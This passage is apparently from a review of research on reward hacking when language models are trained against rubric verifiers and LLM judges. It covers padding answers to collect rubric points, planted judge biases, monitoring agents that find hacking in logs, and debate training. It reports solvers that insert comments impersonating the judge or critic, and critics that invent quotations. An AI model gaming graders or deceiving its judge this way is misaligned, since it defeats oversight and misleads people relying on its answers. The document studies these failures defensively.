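| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200 (19% according to the paper's figures, but a quarter according to its text). The decline was modest, and the final policy was still well above the untrained model. Each setting had only one training run, so the size of the decline could easily differ with another random seed.

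A second team at Scale AI, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), saw the same pattern with another policy in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak. By then the science answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them hit the length limit, so some of the fall may have come from answers being cut off.

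Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so no criterion earned points every time. Leaving out about half raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly changed in medicine and rose by about 2 points in science, so the main benefit was a slower decline. These were also single runs.

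### How verifiers go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in which a verifier newly credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described each error in a sentence, without mentioning the medical or scientific content, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main kinds:

- Partial credit (36.0%). The criterion has several parts and the answer meets only some, such as explaining how to take a temperature without saying which reading counts as a fever.
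- Reading between the lines (34.6%). The answer never makes the required point, or makes it without the required reason, and the verifier fills in the rest.
- Loose matching (29.4%). The answer covers the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific claim. "Fevers in babies can be serious" is not the same as "this baby needs urgent care".

The verifier's most common specific error, at 32.9% of cases, was crediting a criterion with two required parts when the answer included only one. It did this despite explicit instructions to reject such answers, so a clearer prompt alone may not fix the problem.

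GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both verifiers, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from one model's weaknesses. That seems plausible, although the same two models described and sorted every case, which could make the mixes look more alike than they are.

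### How good is the panel?

The exploitation rate is only as accurate as the panel's rejections. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and is 100 for a perfect match. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

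But gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 and 80.1, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. When the panel rejects a criterion that gpt-oss-120b credited, it isn't clear which is right. Some of the 15–28% exploitation under gpt-oss-120b may just be disagreement between equally good graders. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because all three panel members have to reject a criterion, but the rates are lower bounds only if the three don't make the same mistakes.

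The experts also graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, using different rubrics. Nobody had trained those models against these verifiers. A judge that grades ordinary answers well can still misgrade answers from a policy that has learned to exploit it.

### Better coverage, worse answers

Even with a perfect verifier, the rubric might measure the wrong things. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

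The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On 304 of the 432 prompts without ties, the majority preferred the trained policy's answer when judging with the rubric and the untrained model's when judging without it.

These are the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
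|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The answers had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. All three judges rated them higher for completeness and lower for correctness, conciseness and relevance. With a better verifier, the overall rating still fell, but by less. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

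The judges without the rubric did have instructions, which probably affected the result. These asked for separate ratings of conciseness and relevance, and said that a long answer with several errors should score below a short, accurate one. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, show how much such wording can matter. One of their trained policies beat the untrained model on only 20.7% of medical prompts when judged with these instructions, but on 88.6% with different ones. They didn't try the second set of instructions on a policy trained with the standard rubric reward, so nobody knows whether judges using it would still prefer the untrained model.

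*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also compared policies trained from Qwen3-4B with the untrained model, using two judges without a rubric. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. The medical result therefore looks fairly solid, while the science result depends on the judge.

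### What the rubrics pay for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward adding things far more than leaving things out. They had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for their 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style feature, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward an answer for avoiding errors or unwanted content had 8.6%. (The classifier couldn't place the rest.)

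This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be misleading, padded or subtly wrong.

Training changed the answers as expected from these weights. The trained policy met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of the avoidance criteria, down from 51.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Yet the judges without the rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before. A policy can add the same disclaimer to every answer without identifying the dangers in a particular case.

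This evidence is only correlational, because all the runs used rubrics with the same imbalance. Across checkpoints, answers that met more inclusion criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). Mahmoud and colleagues compared each prompt only with itself, so differences in difficulty between prompts can't explain this. But all of these quantities rose during training, so they would correlate even if none of them caused another. The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of inclusion criteria met (−0.01), so answers that met more criteria seem to have had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

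The HealthBench results are also inconclusive. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts. HealthBench's own criteria are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on avoidance, but that balance can't explain the smaller loss, because the policy never trained on those criteria and the judges who gave the ratings never saw them. The loss was more likely smaller because the answers grew less on these prompts, to 3,444 characters.

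### Changing the reward

Testing the explanation requires changing the reward and training again. Ryu and colleagues did this with the same medical data and starting model but a newer verifier, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4 graded the results:

| Reward | Rubric coverage | Wins against untrained model | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | n/a | 2,432 |
| Standard weighted sum | 35.7% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
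| More weight on avoidance criteria | 36.4% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 32.5% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Giving more weight to the avoidance criteria barely helped, which suggests that the weights alone don't cause the problem. Adding two general criteria, necessity and factual correctness, didn't help either, perhaps because two items on a list of more than 30 have little influence.

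The reward that worked splits an answer into sentences and measures precision P, the share of sentences that are both correct and needed to meet the rubric. It combines this with the coverage C:

reward = 2PC / (P + C)

Suppose an answer has a coverage of 0.4 and a precision of 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.44. If the policy doubles the answer's length with unnecessary sentences, coverage stays at 0.4 but precision drops to 0.25, and the reward falls to 0.31. The padding would not lower the standard reward.

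The 68% win rate probably overstates the improvement slightly, because the judging prompt also stressed correctness and conciseness. But the same policy won 84.8% of the time with the alternative judging prompt.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead. With a sum, a policy can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones, as in the answer above that explained thermometers and never mentioned urgent care. On HealthBench, the paper measured coverage of each prompt's detailed criteria and a score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while the score on the physicians' agreed criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with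 10,900 characters and met neither of the two agreed criteria for that case.

The researchers then changed one part of the reward at a time. Making the answers 42% shorter left the score on the agreed criteria at 27.1, and changing the weights left it at 25.3. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the score to 34.9. Having the verifier give one score for the whole checklist raised it to 36.7. Both of these changes kept the wording of the criteria, but they recovered less than 40% of the loss. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered very little.

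In both papers, changing the weights did almost nothing, but a reward that stopped the policy from collecting points for repeated easy additions helped. This fits the broader claim by Mahmoud and colleagues, that the rubrics let a policy add material without penalty, better than it fits an explanation based on the 90.2% figure alone.

Li and colleagues used their rubrics to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5 at 67.2. HealthBench also scores answers by how much of a rubric they cover, so part of that lead could come from longer answers that list more.

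### The self-internalization gap

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy answers when it can see the rubric with how it answers when it can't:

1. Put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
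2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in view. Call this ℓ_cond.
3. Compute the same average for the same answer with only the user's prompt in view. Call this ℓ_prompt.
4. Average the difference over all the answers:

Δ = mean of (ℓ_prompt − ℓ_cond)

Suppose the policy gives a typical token of these answers a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. Then Δ is log(0.40/0.50), or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.46, Δ rises to −0.08. A value near zero means the policy already tends to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Unlike validation loss, Δ uses answers the policy writes itself.

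The gap is useful because the policy scores far higher with the rubric in its instructions. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. During training with GPT-4o-mini, the score without the rubric never rose above 0.38. The score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, so the policy was moving towards a fairly stable target.

Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 within each of the four main runs. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both curves rise quickly at first and then level off. The timing of the peaks is a harder test, and in every run Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the verifier's own score kept rising until about the end of training, so it gave no sign of when to stop.

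A developer could therefore stop training when Δ stops rising. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, across three policy sizes, the checkpoint chosen by this rule scored at most 0.13 points (out of 100) below the best checkpoint, as graded by the panel. The checkpoint with the highest verifier score was between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best. The rule worked, but in these runs even choosing by verifier score gave a result close to the best.

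Longer answers don't seem to explain the results. In medicine, answers grew 4.1-fold with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8-fold with gpt-oss-120b, but Δ stalled or reversed only with GPT-4o-mini.

The gap Δ can't detect a bad rubric, because it measures how close the policy is to writing what the rubric rewards. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, Δ kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts.

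Some of the same researchers have since turned the idea into a training method. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) give the rubric to a frozen copy of the original model, then train the policy to match the copy's token probabilities without the rubric. This needs no verifier during training, whereas GRPO on the medical prompts needed about a million verifier calls. Across four models, rubric scores rose by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best answers were also about half as long. Because the original model supplies the target, the policy has no verifier to exploit, but it can still learn whatever faults the rubric encourages. Rezaei and colleagues graded the answers only against rubrics, so they could not tell whether judges without a rubric would have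 preferred the untrained model here too.

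## How much judge error training can tolerate

More accurate judges usually cost more to run, so developers want to know how many mistakes training can tolerate. In two papers from the company Handshake AI, models trained on error-prone rewards often did nearly as well as models trained on more accurate rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained coding models on deliberately corrupted test results. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models against twelve LLM judges that differed widely in price and quality.

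Two other papers found serious harm. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) corrupted an exactly known reward in seven ways. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) built CHERRL, an environment that plants a chosen bias in a rubric judge. In both, policies learned to exploit some of the errors.

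The set-ups differ a lot:

| Experiment | Task | Policy | Training steps | Reference measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted test results | Short Python problems | Mainly Qwen3-8B | About 260 | The uncorrupted tests |
| Twelve LLM judges | Medical, legal and financial questions | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | 100 or 50 | Three frontier models |
| Damaged exact reward | Explaining access decisions | A 4B model | 150 | The exact reward |
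| Planted bias (CHERRL) | Instruction following, medical questions | Qwen3-4B | More than 490 | The same judge without the bias |

The most important difference is in the kind of error.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and nothing else about the answer matters. These errors are random. A policy that is right with probability c has an expected reward of

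f + (t − f)c

Suppose a judge accepts a fraction t = 0.9 of correct answers and f = 0.3 of wrong ones. A policy that is right 40% of the time then gets an average reward of 0.54, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.66. The judge's errors shrink the advantage of correct answers, but correct answers still earn more reward on average whenever t is greater than f. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) summarises a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues with the same condition, in which learning can succeed if t − f is positive and collapses if it is negative.

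Systematic errors depend on a feature of the answer other than its correctness, and the policy may be able to control that feature. Suppose a second verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of ordinary wrong answers, but 90% of wrong answers that contain a certain heading. Without the heading, a policy that is right 40% of the time has an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42. With the heading, its expected reward is 0.9, which it could otherwise reach only by being right every time. Once every answer has the heading, being right no longer increases the expected reward.

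This second verifier would score better on an ordinary accuracy check. If 1% of wrong answers have the heading before training, its overall false-positive rate is 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or 10.8%, compared with 30% for the first verifier. How soon a policy finds such a flaw depends on its exposure, the measure Lyu and colleagues tested.

### What random errors cost

In the coding experiment, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye used 374 training problems and 90 validation problems, each with three tests. GRPO compared 16 answers to each problem. With a set probability, the researchers reversed every test result for all 16 answers, and they drew again each time the problem came up. They then scored the policy with the real tests, averaging two late checkpoints over three to six runs per error rate:

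| Error rate | Score | Change from no errors, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

The average loss at 20% was very small, although the interval includes a loss of nearly 3 points. At 50% the score fell to 0.355 and varied widely between runs.

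Reversing every reward in a group is an unusually mild kind of error. It turns each advantage A into −A, so with an error rate p the expected advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At an error rate of 20% that is 0.6A, which still has the right sign. The error also reverses the order of the whole group, never just part of it. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed the results of individual answers at a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, a bigger loss than from reversing whole groups at 20%, though only two runs support that result.

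Random verifier errors also did limited damage on arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random error rates of 20% and 50% slowed learning, but the models ended up about as accurate as with a perfect verifier.

### Damaging an exact reward

Arunkumar and colleagues chose a task in which a program can compute the true reward. An access policy allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations, so the program can find every minimal set of features that determines a decision. The model must state the decision and cite the features that determine it. Its score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of the necessary features that it cites), with deductions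 for wrong decisions and excessive length.

The researchers also measured each verifier's selection error before training. This is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. All policies started from the same model, which scored 0.731. These are their true scores on 96 held-out cases after 150 steps, with two figures where there were two runs:

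| Verifier | Selection error | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |

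The second and third verifiers don't penalise irrelevant features, so the policies padded their lists. In one late example, a policy cited eight features when three had determined the decision. The second verifier gave one of its policies 0.940 on the held-out cases, while the true score was 0.667.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed in a different way. Nearly every answer got the decision right, so all the answers in a group usually received the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal.

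Some inaccurate verifiers did no harm. One used an outdated access policy with a rule missing and scored answers 0.31 to 0.38 too low, yet the models trained with it reached 0.875 and 0.840. A verifier that lowers every score in a group by the same amount doesn't change which answers training reinforces. An LLM judge, Claude Haiku, also worked well, with a final score of 0.865 in a single run, which supports the case for cheap judges.

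The damage done here by a 15% rate of random misreadings doesn't necessarily conflict with the coding experiment, because the two rates measure different things. With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one corrupts 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of answers. But slower learning alone can't explain why the scores ended below where they started. The optimiser may have contributed, since the same verifier had produced a score of 0.083 before the researchers limited the size of the gradients.

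Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The second verifier in the table produced worse policies than the exact reward did in all ten new runs, and the gap exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. But the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. They tested several explanations for why it was smaller, but none accounted for it.

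### What comes with the exploit

The harm from a systematic error also depends on what else the policy does when it exploits the error. Egashira and colleagues set their arithmetic verifier to give full reward to any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and still did most sums correctly, but its accuracy levelled off too early. When the word was "python", the policy wrote fake code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

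To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantages, under a perfect verifier, of answers containing a trigger phrase before training. Common phrases with a negative average led to collapse, while those with a positive average led to a plateau. Using the perfect verifier at every tenth step mostly repaired a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step.

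Systematically rejecting correct answers did less damage than systematically accepting wrong ones. One verifier rejected every answer written in English, so one policy learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic almost normally. Training pushes a policy away from a style that the verifier wrongly rejects, but wrongly accepting a style creates no such pressure.

CHERRL shows how long a policy can take to find a flaw. One Qwen3.5-27B judge grades the answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or self-praise. The first judge's score is the reference.

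Wang and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures passed set thresholds. One was the gap between the two rewards, and the other was the share of top-scoring answers with the feature. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the most common result:

| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
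| Medical questions | Words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

In the other two combinations, the policy never exploited the bias. The researchers suspect that those features were too rare.

The odds ratio for the first 60 steps is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones praise themselves, the ratio is (0.2/0.8) / (0.3/0.7), or 0.58. When the ratio is low, training towards better answers at first discourages the feature. The pattern held at different bonus sizes, but the evidence comes from a handful of combinations and one policy model.

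The damage also varied by bonus. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with the unbiased judge. It scored 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus and 44.4 with the words bonus, still slightly above its starting score.

### Cheap judges in practice

Planted errors are simpler than a real judge's errors. The coding experiment included two runs in which an LLM predicted the test results instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after about 40 steps and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller judge accepted more incorrect results. This looks like reward hacking, which would count against the claim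 in the paper's title that an imperfect verifier is good enough.

*A Cheap Verifier* tested many more judges, as rubric verifiers. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) graded the trained policies and also provided the reference verdicts for checking the verifiers. These are some of the results on hard HealthBench questions, where F1 measures agreement with the reference verdicts:

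| Verifier | F1 | Score of Qwen3-8B policy | Score of Qwen3-1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as verifiers, but training with one produced a policy that scored 0.34, and training with the other produced a policy that scored 0.08, worse than no training. Plesner and colleagues could not explain the failure. With LFM2 24B as the verifier, the smallest policy's answers shrank to about one token.

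Across the three subjects, the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma 4 26B as the verifier scored on average 1 point below the best policy in each comparison. Grading cost 98.8% less than it would have with the frontier models. However, the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results. They also didn't train any policy with a frontier model as the verifier, so we don't know how much better that would have been. Each result comes from essentially one run.

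These results are compatible with the evidence of hacking. The experiment had no dedicated test for hacking, and the frontier models graded with the same rubrics, so their scores couldn't show harm that the rubrics missed. On the legal and financial questions, the average answer grew from around 2,000 tokens to 4,900, nearly reaching the 5,000-token limit. Training was also short. Four of the six exploits in CHERRL began after step 100, and the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues saw with a weak verifier came after step 200. Step counts are only roughly comparable because the amount of data per step differs between experiments, but a cheap judge that works for 100 steps could still fail later.

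### Which check predicts the outcome

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores over many prompts, which can be very misleading for training. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt deserve 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard prompt deserve 0.3 and 0.2. A judge that gives 0.9 to both easy answers and 0.3 to both hard ones has a correlation of 0.99 with the right scores. But its scores don't show which answer to either prompt is better, so they give GRPO no training signal.

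*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this problem on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved just 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

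Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Landesberg didn't train any policies, so applying these results to GRPO, which also compares answers to the same prompt, is an inference.

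Arunkumar and colleagues did test a ranking measure against training. They fitted the loss in true score, relative to training with the exact reward, as

loss = b × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which the rewards within a group differ. A short trial run can estimate u. The constant b was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score answers too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.5, an optimistic verifier would cost 0.18. In the replication, the constant for optimistic verifiers was only 0.57, which makes the loss 0.06. The formula may therefore help to rank verifiers by risk, but it can't say how much damage to expect.

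One result conflicts with even that use. Egashira and colleagues had a verifier accept wrong sums within a certain distance of the right answer, and accuracy levelled off. When it accepted wrong sums on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start but training went worse, probably because it pushed the policy steadily towards answers that were too high or too low. If a yes-or-no verifier never rejects a correct answer, its selection error is half its false-positive rate, because each wrong answer it accepts ties with the correct one. Ranking the two verifiers by selection error alone would therefore have made the more harmful one look safer.

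Which check works best also depends on which runs are compared. In *A Cheap Verifier*, a verifier's accuracy accounted for about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of verifier, but that analysis left out Qwen3 8B as a verifier. When the researchers included it and looked only at the 8-billion-parameter policies, no measure accounted for more than about 10% of the variation, and accuracy did not identify the verifier that did the most damage.

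### Finding hacking in the logs

If checks before training are unreliable, developers can look for hacking in the training logs. The CHERRL paper describes an agent that does this using Qwen3.5-plus. The agent sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the unbiased scores or the planted feature. It compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a shortcut that the policy may have learned, writes code to count how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down the step at which its use began to rise sharply.

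The agent found hacking in all six runs where it had occurred. In five of them, its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference date. In the sixth, the format bias spread gradually, and the estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range that the different thresholds gave. A general coding agent running on the same model was less precise, with a total error of 198 steps compared with 120. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed points and had no tools, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing it the rewards didn't help.

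All six runs contained hacking, so they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one planted bias. The agent read the complete log after training finished, so it could compare early answers with ones written hundreds of steps later. A developer watching a live run has to recognise the shortcut earlier, when it appears in fewer answers.

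## Two countermeasures: a debating opponent and penalties for flagged outputs

Finding an exploit in the logs doesn't remove it from the policy that learned it. Stronger verifiers and rewritten judging prompts have had mixed results, so researchers have also tried changing the training. One approach trains an opponent to argue against each answer when the judge evaluates it. Another uses a monitor to flag suspicious answers, then penalises or discards them.

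### One model solves, another attacks

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested debate at Google DeepMind on competition-style maths problems. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or training on a judge's scores. A single policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the solver and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that rate but soon passed it.

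A training step went like this:

1. The solver reasons privately, then writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the visible solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides eight times whether the final answer is correct. It never sees the reference answer.
4. The solver's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
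5. Both roles update the same policy. For each problem, the software picks one of the two turns at random and samples several versions of it, so about half of each batch trains the solver.

At deployment, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney. The critic may even lie, as long as its attacks improve the solver's answers.

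Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two simpler set-ups. In one, the same judge graded the solver with no critic. In the other, the solver's reward came from the reference answers. These are the results on held-out problems:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63% | Fell |
| Judge with critic | 74.74% | Stayed level |
| Reference answers | 77.30% | Stayed level |

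With the critic, the score was 74.74, which closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts (72.63) and training on the true answers (77.30).

### What the critic prevented

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of answers when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights never changed.

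The researchers tracked this decline with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

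Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts all 75 along with 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 80% of the time, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is only 0.40. The judge's MCC fell steadily without the critic. With the critic, it stayed stable for much longer, and the solver did not learn to impersonate anyone.

Keeping accuracy level after the peak matters more than gaining the two extra points. On most tasks that need a judge, developers have no reference answers, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and may well stop training too late.

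The 45% figure is quite uncertain because it depends on a single run with reference answers. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the figure would be 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident, because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent. Taking the highest point of each run may also favour debate slightly, since a long plateau offers more chances for a lucky high score than a short peak does.

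Slower training could explain part of the stability. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. At any given step, the solver had therefore been optimised against the judge much less than in the run without a critic. Slower training alone would delay the decline but wouldn't obviously raise the peak. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would help separate the effect of slower training from that of the critic.

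### The critic hacks the judge too

In early experiments the critic had no length limit. The judge favoured long critiques, so the critiques grew until the critic won on almost every problem. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy collapsed. A solver that loses whether it is right or wrong gets no useful signal from its reward, which would explain the collapse.

The researchers fixed this by limiting the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalizing the critic for exceeding the limit. They did not limit the private reasoning. Accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the game. A short critique, though, leaves little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate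 training unless developers restrict the players.

Asking the critic to be honest didn't work. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. It had learned to raise useful objections about steps the solver had skipped, along with mostly unhelpful quibbles about the wording of the problem. The reward also overrode the prompt, with a more welcome result, when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. After training, the solver's peak accuracy was about as high as usual, apparently because solving the problem was still the easiest way to win.

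Debate helped more with a weaker judge. To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Adding a critic kept its verdicts accurate for longer, and letting the solver reply to the critique helped further. With both, the solver was nearly as accurate as in the main debate runs, which used the stronger judge. But the debates were poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver answered in bold capitals.

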